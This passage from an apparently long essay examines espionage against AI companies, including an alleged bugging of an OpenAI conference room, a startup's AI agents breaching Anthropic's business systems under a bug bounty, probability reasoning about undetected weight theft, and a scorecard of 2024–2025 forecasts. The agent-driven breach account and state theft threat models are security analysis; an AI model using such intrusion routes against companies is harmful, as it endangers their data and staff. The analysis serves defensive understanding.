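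But the complaint doesn't allege spying. Prosecutors wrote that Alfozan might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that in November, the judge who had ordered him held without bail released him on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), the defense said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that nobody should presume their investigation was over. They had earlier warned that more serious charges might follow.

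If a Saudi connection is proven, this would be the first case in this section backed by a state. The main forecasts leave out Saudi Arabia. They focus almost entirely on China, with some attention to Russia, Iran and North Korea, but a wealthy country trying to build its own AI industry has some of the same motives for spying.

A recorder in a room like this picks up plans and perhaps some algorithmic secrets, so using one still wouldn't be an attempt to take weights. The plans could, however, help a state choose when to steal a model.

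### Cathedral and Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, the startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had needed less than 12 hours to find a way into Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty program, which invites outsiders to look for security flaws. The startup sells AI security tools to companies and the American government, and its founders used to work for DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office.

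凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *The Washington Post*, says that researchers at an AI startup reached Anthropic's meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and staff chat about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that they had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said they had not touched model weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with its models. It also said they had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed.

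The two companies disagree about how much this matters. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications, broke some of the program's rules and didn't disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to the minimum. Both have commercial reasons for their accounts, since Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack and Anthropic has customers to reassure. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the *Post*'s request. He thought the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

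Nobody disputes that the intruders read some of the messages between Anthropic staff. The hacker who breached OpenAI in 2023 obtained similar material. If Dean is right that a damaging share of a month's best ideas fits in one kilobyte, a few chat messages could be very valuable, and a company that guards its model weights well could still lose those ideas.

The case also shows a problem with RAND's classes, which date from 2024. An OC2 operation lasts several weeks, but Cathedral's agents found a way in within half a day, so the same budget now buys more attempts than it did then. States can use agents too, so a standard operation by a major service may soon achieve what once took a much larger one.

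### Has anyone confirmed a theft of weights?

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. The closest is the Gladstone insiders' claim of regular theft, which nobody has publicly confirmed.

These cases are only part of the public record, which isn't a representative sample of espionage against AI companies. Ding and the OpenAI engineer became known through arrests, Cathedral reported itself, and someone told a newspaper about the 2023 hacker. A capable intelligence service tries to avoid all three kinds of exposure, so it isn't surprising that, apart from the distillation companies, the attackers seem to have been individuals or a small team.

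For example, suppose that in the past few years foreign services ran ten careful operations against AI companies, and freelancers and disloyal employees ran ten clumsy ones. If each clumsy operation had a 40% chance of becoming public and each careful one had a 5% chance, the public would hear of four clumsy operations on average, and there would be a 60% chance that it heard of no state operation. The public record could therefore look much as it does now even if states were just as active as everyone else.

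### What silence proves

The lack of a confirmed theft is some evidence that none has happened, and the evidence is stronger if a larger share of thefts would have become public. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if someone initially thought there was a 30% chance that a state had already stolen a frontier model's weights, and that 40% of successful thefts would be public by now, the lack of a confirmed theft would lower that 30% to about 20%.

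If a theft has happened in 300 of 1,000 possible worlds and is public in 120 of those, someone who has heard of no theft must be in one of the other 880. A secret theft has happened in 180 of those 880, so their estimate of the probability of a theft should fall from 30% to about 20%.

If *p* is the starting probability that a theft has happened and *d* is the share of thefts that would be public by now, the probability of a theft given no public report is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

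| Share of thefts public by now | Starting belief 10% | Starting belief 30% | Starting belief 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 28% | 57% |
| 20% | 8% | 26% | 55% |
| 40% | 6% | 20% | 47% |
| 60% | 4% | 15% | 38% |
| 80% | 2% | 8% | 23% |

In most of the table, the starting estimate affects the result more than the lack of public reports does. Someone who starts at 30% would have to assume that about 88% of thefts become public for the lack of reports alone to bring their estimate below 5%.

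A rate that high is hard to defend, because a theft becomes public only if somebody notices it and discloses it. Suppose the American government notices 47% of thefts, the figure from Dean's poll, and half of those become public. The rate would then be about 24%, and the belief would fall only from 30% to 25%. The rate could be higher because companies have grown, more people would know about a theft, and leaks are common. But OpenAI didn't report its 2023 intrusion even to law enforcement, and a company would have stronger reasons to keep quiet about the loss of its best model.

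A single rate also ignores how long ago a theft happened. If the 30% is split evenly between a theft in the past year and an earlier one, and 60% of earlier thefts but only 10% of recent ones would be public by now, then silence lowers the probability of an earlier theft from 15% to 7% but leaves the probability of a recent one at 15%. The latter stays the same because silence also rules out many earlier thefts, which offsets the few recent thefts it rules out. The recent period matters most because, in the forecasts, weights gain most of their value after 2024.

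Modest evidence of a theft can offset the silence. At a disclosure rate of 40%, silence is 0.6 times as likely if there has been a theft as if there hasn't. Other evidence that is about 1.7 times as likely if there has been a theft would therefore bring the estimated probability of a theft back to the starting 30%. The Gladstone insiders' claim would have this effect for someone who thinks it is that strong and hadn't already counted it in their starting estimate.

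All of this concerns successful thefts. A government's order for a top-priority operation leaves much less evidence than a theft, especially while the operation is still recruiting people and hasn't taken anything. If only 5% of such orders would be public by now, the absence of public reports should lower a 30% estimate that a government has given one to 29%.

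## How the forecasts of 2024 and 2025 have fared

Several dates that forecasters gave in 2024 and 2025 have now passed. Aschenbrenner expected the key breakthroughs for AGI to leak from American AI companies to China by June 2026, and *AI 2027* describes what China's leaders and spies do during 2026. Governments hide much of this behavior, so scoring these forecasts requires a rule for claims that outsiders can't confirm or rule out.

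### The scores

Each claim in the table gets one of four verdicts:

- Borne out: the event has happened by the date given, and the public evidence would probably look different if the claim were false.
- Wrong: the date has passed, and the public evidence contradicts the claim or lacks something that people would almost certainly have seen.
- Not yet due: the date is after December 5, 2026, and the event hasn't publicly happened.
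- Cannot be checked: the date has passed, or was never definite, and the public evidence could look the same whether the claim was true or false.

| Forecast | Due | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: American companies leak key AGI breakthroughs to China | June 2026 | Evidence shows whether an important unpublished method reached China | Cannot be checked |
| Aschenbrenner: AI becomes the first priority of every intelligence agency | "Next few years" | Agencies' rankings of their targets become public | Cannot be checked |
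| Aschenbrenner: freely downloadable models fall far behind closed ones | About mid-2026 | The gap exceeds a year | Wrong |
| Aschenbrenner: AI can do an AI researcher's job | End of 2027 | A company could replace its researchers with AI | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027*: the leading American company is 3–9 months ahead of its American competitors | Late 2025 | The lead is at least three months | Wrong |
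| *AI 2027*: that company has SL2 security | Early 2026 | Outside grades center on SL2 | Borne out |
| *AI 2027*: it reaches SL3 | Mid-2026 | Outside grades agree on SL3 | Cannot be checked |
| *AI 2027*: China is about six months behind | Mid-2026 | Most estimates fall between three and nine months | Borne out |
| *AI 2027*: China starts to centralize its AI research | Mid-2026 | Leading companies pool their work, and most new chips go to one site | Wrong |
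| *AI 2027*: Chinese intelligence steps up its plans to steal weights | Mid-2026 | Orders, budgets or a participant's account become public | Cannot be checked |
| *AI 2027*: the Pentagon greatly expands its contracts with the leading company | Late 2026 | Direct contracts reach hundreds of millions of dollars | Borne out |
| *AI 2027*: AI is nearly as good as the best human hackers | February 2027 | A model finds serious flaws that experts have missed for years | Borne out |
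| *AI 2027*: China steals the best American model | February 2027 | The company or a government confirms the theft | Not yet due |
| SL5 Task Force: companies have the option of SL5 | May 2028 | Outside assessors agree that a company could reach SL5 within six months | Not yet due |
| Most participants at the FAR.Labs workshop: a state steals frontier weights | End of 2029 | The company or a government confirms the theft | Not yet due |

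The verdicts on the security forecasts depend on outsiders' grades, and those from 2025 make SL2 the best guess for early 2026. The claim about SL3 is harder to score because the latest grade for OpenAI and Anthropic, "at or below SL3", is equally consistent with a company having reached SL3 on schedule or still being at SL2.

The SL5 Task Force still has time, but the groundwork is incomplete. In 2026, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, was still recommending that government agencies agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test the guidelines in a government facility.

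### Did the breakthroughs leak?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner was thinking mainly of new training methods, such as reinforcement learning, that would get companies past the data wall, the shortage of new training data. Within months, OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025, so China had a comparable method about seven months into the 24-month window.

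A leak would explain this, but DeepSeek's engineers could also have worked out the method themselves once o1 showed it was possible. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* cites R1 as evidence that algorithms spread through papers and reverse engineering. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the research group Epoch AI considers parts of DeepSeek's model design real innovations. But the post also says that distillation makes it hard to tell how much of China's progress is its own.

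Suppose China had an 80% chance of keeping up if there was a leak and a 60% chance if there wasn't. Seeing China keep up would then raise the probability of a leak from 50% to only 57%.

Aschenbrenner's wording makes the claim even harder to refute. He expected a few American companies to be far ahead "unless they instantly leak the algorithmic secrets". That exception lets him say the secrets leaked now that China has kept up, though he could also have cited a two-year Chinese lag as evidence that they were as valuable as he thought.

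Aschenbrenner also predicted, without that exception, that closed models would pull much further ahead of downloadable ones. The *Two-Year Scorecard* calls this his clearest miss, because the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were only three to six months behind the best closed models in mid-2026. A commenter objected that the best models were still closed and that investors clearly expected them to stay ahead. That is true, but a lead of a few months is much smaller than Aschenbrenner predicted.

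People have drawn opposite conclusions about the espionage forecast from the same public record. For *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) had the AI model Claude check the essay's claims in March 2026, and the results list espionage and China's leaders "waking up" among the things Aschenbrenner got right. One commenter disagreed, writing that China had not used a state cyberattack to steal weights or secrets. Another doubted that we should expect enough evidence by now to tell. The last view is the most defensible, because the known cases of Chinese spying don't show that a key breakthrough leaked, and one could have leaked without becoming known.

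The claim about intelligence agencies has a similar problem. In principle, one agency that ranks something else first would refute it, because Aschenbrenner wrote "every". But he expected the change only after foreign governments "wake up to AGI", so if a leaked document showed that an agency ranked AI fifth, he could reply that its government hadn't woken up yet.

### What China did in public

Estimates of China's lag in 2026 range from about three to seven months, so AI 2027's figure of six months was a good one. Most of these estimates compare publicly available models, while AI 2027 compares China with OpenBrain's best model, released or not. The difference seemed small in early 2026. An AI 2027 author agreed, in the comments on the AI Futures Project's grading of the scenario, that companies were releasing their best coding agents only about a month after they started using them internally.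 Anthropic has since held back stronger models, so the full gap may be larger now.

But this forecast mostly extended the situation of the time. In May 2025, a month after the scenario came out, the security company Recorded Future (2025) estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind. Anyone who predicted no change would have done about as well, and the same is true of the SL2 forecast.

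The claim about centralization was much bolder. In the scenario, a single collective uses almost half of China's AI computing power by mid-2026, and over 80% of new chips go to one site. But in April, Mahmood described China's computing power as split among many companies. In September, American agencies accused six of them of distilling American models, and Moonshot and Z.AI were still releasing their own competing models. Moving most of a country's new AI chips to one place would be hard to hide, so the lack of any sign of it counts heavily against the claim, though an order to share research methods would be easier to hide.

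Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote the scenario's most important points, such as the timeline and the government's involvement, as they thought most likely, and filled in other details knowing that each was improbable. The verdict here therefore depends on whether China began to pool its AI research, not on which nuclear plant it chose for its data center.

The scenario dated centralization to mid-2026, about 14 months after publication. A defender could also say that it is just late. If events move at 75% of the scenario's speed, those 14 months become about 19, which points to November 2026. At 65% they become almost 22, which points to early 2027. If China nationalizes its AI companies next spring, "late" will be a better description than "wrong". But a forecast can't be proved wrong if its date can be moved whenever nothing happens.

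Outside observers disagree about how committed Beijing is to AGI. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson 2025) describes it as a top-priority project within the Party's increasingly centralized technology planning. But Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in April that China appeared to be running a different AI race from the United States, where companies pursue the most capable systems regardless of cost.

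One participant in the discussion of Harris's review went further, arguing that Beijing was hindering Chinese companies by discouraging imports of Nvidia's chips in order to build up Huawei. The scenario's General Secretary, who commits fully to the AI race in mid-2026, would be unlikely to do that.

### The AI 2027 team's own grades

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025. Their main estimate was that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, averaged across categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, but seven of those were about computing power, and Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't want that one category to count for almost half the grade.

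The individual results varied a lot:

- The team predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The best score had been 72%, and it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain.
- OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. By May 2026, valuations were about on schedule.

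The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI was speeding up AI research. In a comment to Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo explained that the team had overestimated this speedup at the start of 2025, and that it then grew about as quickly as they had expected, but from a lower starting point. METR's November estimate supports this explanation, since it put the speedup ahead of the scenario.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, including the prediction that AI would be a good hacker. Some of these predictions were easy to get right. For example, they admitted that their description of how companies shape a model's behavior was already true when they published it. Their clearest qualitative miss was the size of OpenBrain's lead, since they now put the gap between the top American companies at zero to two months.

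None of these grades is about espionage. They cover events only through the end of 2025, and in the scenario China's leaders don't join the race until mid-2026. By early October 2026 the AI Futures Project had published two more updates to its forecasts of AI progress, but no second grading. The figure of "65% on track" for *AI 2027* therefore doesn't measure whether its predictions about Chinese spies are coming true.

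### FutureSearch's review, and China since April

FutureSearch found the AI 2027 scenario far-fetched in 2025, but its April 2026 review found an "unnerving number of parallels" with real events. In the scenario, the Pentagon begins to expand its contracts with OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, in late 2026. The actual Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025. It later threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make the company drop some of its safety restrictions. Anthropic also kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, much as OpenBrain does with its Agent-2 model.

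People looking back at a forecast can easily find too many parallels. In May 2027 of the scenario, the authorities sideline or fire people who sympathize with AI safety. FutureSearch matched this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which a judge later blocked. The two events are quite different, because the Pentagon was in a dispute with a whole company rather than purging individuals. FutureSearch conceded that it couldn't measure how many of the scenario's details were right.

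A fixed list of predictions makes it harder to count only the successes. *AI 2027 Tracker: One Year of Predictions vs Reality* (2026) follows 53 predictions. In April it listed 27 (51%) as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and nine as not yet testable. Its author concluded that the scenario's risks were arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them, citing Mythos, whose hacking ability came about a year early, while most predictions about capabilities were running behind. This seems inconsistent with the tracker's own count, which lists only four of the 53 as "behind".

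FutureSearch also took how little had come from China as evidence against China having a major role. Much more is public now. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached first place on a web development leaderboard in July, according to State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). The American advisory on distillation came out in September, and the Party's theory journal published a warning about an intelligence explosion in November. China clearly has a larger role than it seemed to in April.

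China's role still differs from the one in *AI 2027*, where a state-run project catches up by stealing a model. In reality, several competing Chinese companies have stayed close by distilling American models and doing their own engineering, and they give many of their models away. FutureSearch's doubts about nationalization have therefore held up well, while its doubts about China's general importance have held up poorly.

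The distillation campaigns show why seeing little espionage in a given year is weak evidence that little is happening. They began in late 2024 at the latest, so they were under way throughout the year in which FutureSearch saw little from China. Some of this activity was already public in April, when Helen Toner of Georgetown University cited recent distillation by Chinese companies in testimony to the Senate (CSET (2026)). The government's full account came five months later. A state that recruited employees to steal weights would leave much less evidence than distillation does, because distillation leaves records with the American companies that sell access to their models.

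### Which claims did better

Forecasts of AI capabilities did best. Aschenbrenner and AI 2027 predicted the direction of progress correctly and erred mostly on timing. Some abilities arrived later than predicted and others, such as hacking, much earlier. These forecasts extend trends that many people measure, so people also notice the errors quickly.

Forecasters were right that the American government would become much more involved with AI companies, but they were less accurate about the form this would take. Aschenbrenner expected a hard turn toward security. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* points out that the United States instead loosened its export controls on chips, and finds no sign of the voluntary merger of AI companies or the trillions in public money that he had called for. He didn't expect the government-run AGI project until 2027 or 2028.

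Forecasters were right about adversaries' conduct where little changed, but their predictions of large public changes were wrong. Nobody can score their other claims about adversaries, because those concern secret decisions.

Some outside evidence suggests that political forecasts about AI are harder. The State of AI Report has published predictions every year since 2018 and graded 69 of them. Of the 18 it labels as research, ten were hits, three partly right and five misses. Of the 14 on geopolitics and policy, five were hits, five partly right and four misses. As expected, a smaller share of the political predictions were hits, but the numbers are small and the political questions may just have been more ambitious.

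### Making a forecast of espionage testable

In *AI 2027*, China steals the best American model in February 2027. If nobody has reported a theft by March, this claim will move from "not yet due" to "cannot be checked", as with Aschenbrenner's leak. Readers could still test the scenario's version of events, which includes some that people would notice. The United States and China reposition forces around Taiwan, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. If none of that happens, the story is wrong as written, though a quieter theft remains possible.

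The State of AI Report makes a more testable claim for 2027, that AI-led hacking will get someone a full copy of a leading company's closed frontier model. The claim names one event and excludes the theft of code or documents, but it has no rule for secret thefts. The report generally didn't grade earlier predictions as hits when evidence was missing, so it would probably grade a secret theft as a miss. The claim also leaves out thefts by human hackers or bribed employees, and it would count an AI-led theft by criminals.

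Aschenbrenner's claim that AI will become the first priority of every intelligence agency needs more work. "Every agency" has to become a particular government. "First priority" has to become something that the government does, because its rankings are secret. The claim also needs a deadline, a source that settles it and a probability. One version would be:

There is a 15% chance that, before January 1, 2030, the US government will publicly accuse a Chinese state agency of an operation to copy a closed frontier model's weights that lasted more than a year and used both hacking and a recruited employee.

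The length of the operation and the two methods are proxies for priority, since a standard operation lasts about a year. They are imperfect because a long but cheap operation could meet both conditions, while a huge one that took six months would not meet the one on length.

The 15% combines two estimates. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that China mounts such an operation in time, and a 25% chance that the United States then discovers it and makes the accusation before the deadline. Multiplying these gives 15%. Someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance of the operation, and agrees about the 25%, should say 2.5%. (Both figures ignore false accusations.)

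Under the new wording, if the accusation comes, it will be strong evidence for the first forecaster, who considered it six times as likely as the second did. If it doesn't, that will be only weak evidence for the second, because the first gave that outcome 85% and the second gave it 97.5%.

If no accusation has appeared after 2030, a forecaster who published the 60% and the 25% separately can't explain this by claiming that such operations almost never become public, because they already put the chance of exposure at one in four. Forecasters can also add claims that will settle sooner, such as whether the American intelligence agencies' next Annual Threat Assessment, expected in March 2027, will mention the theft of model weights. The last two editions didn't mention it.
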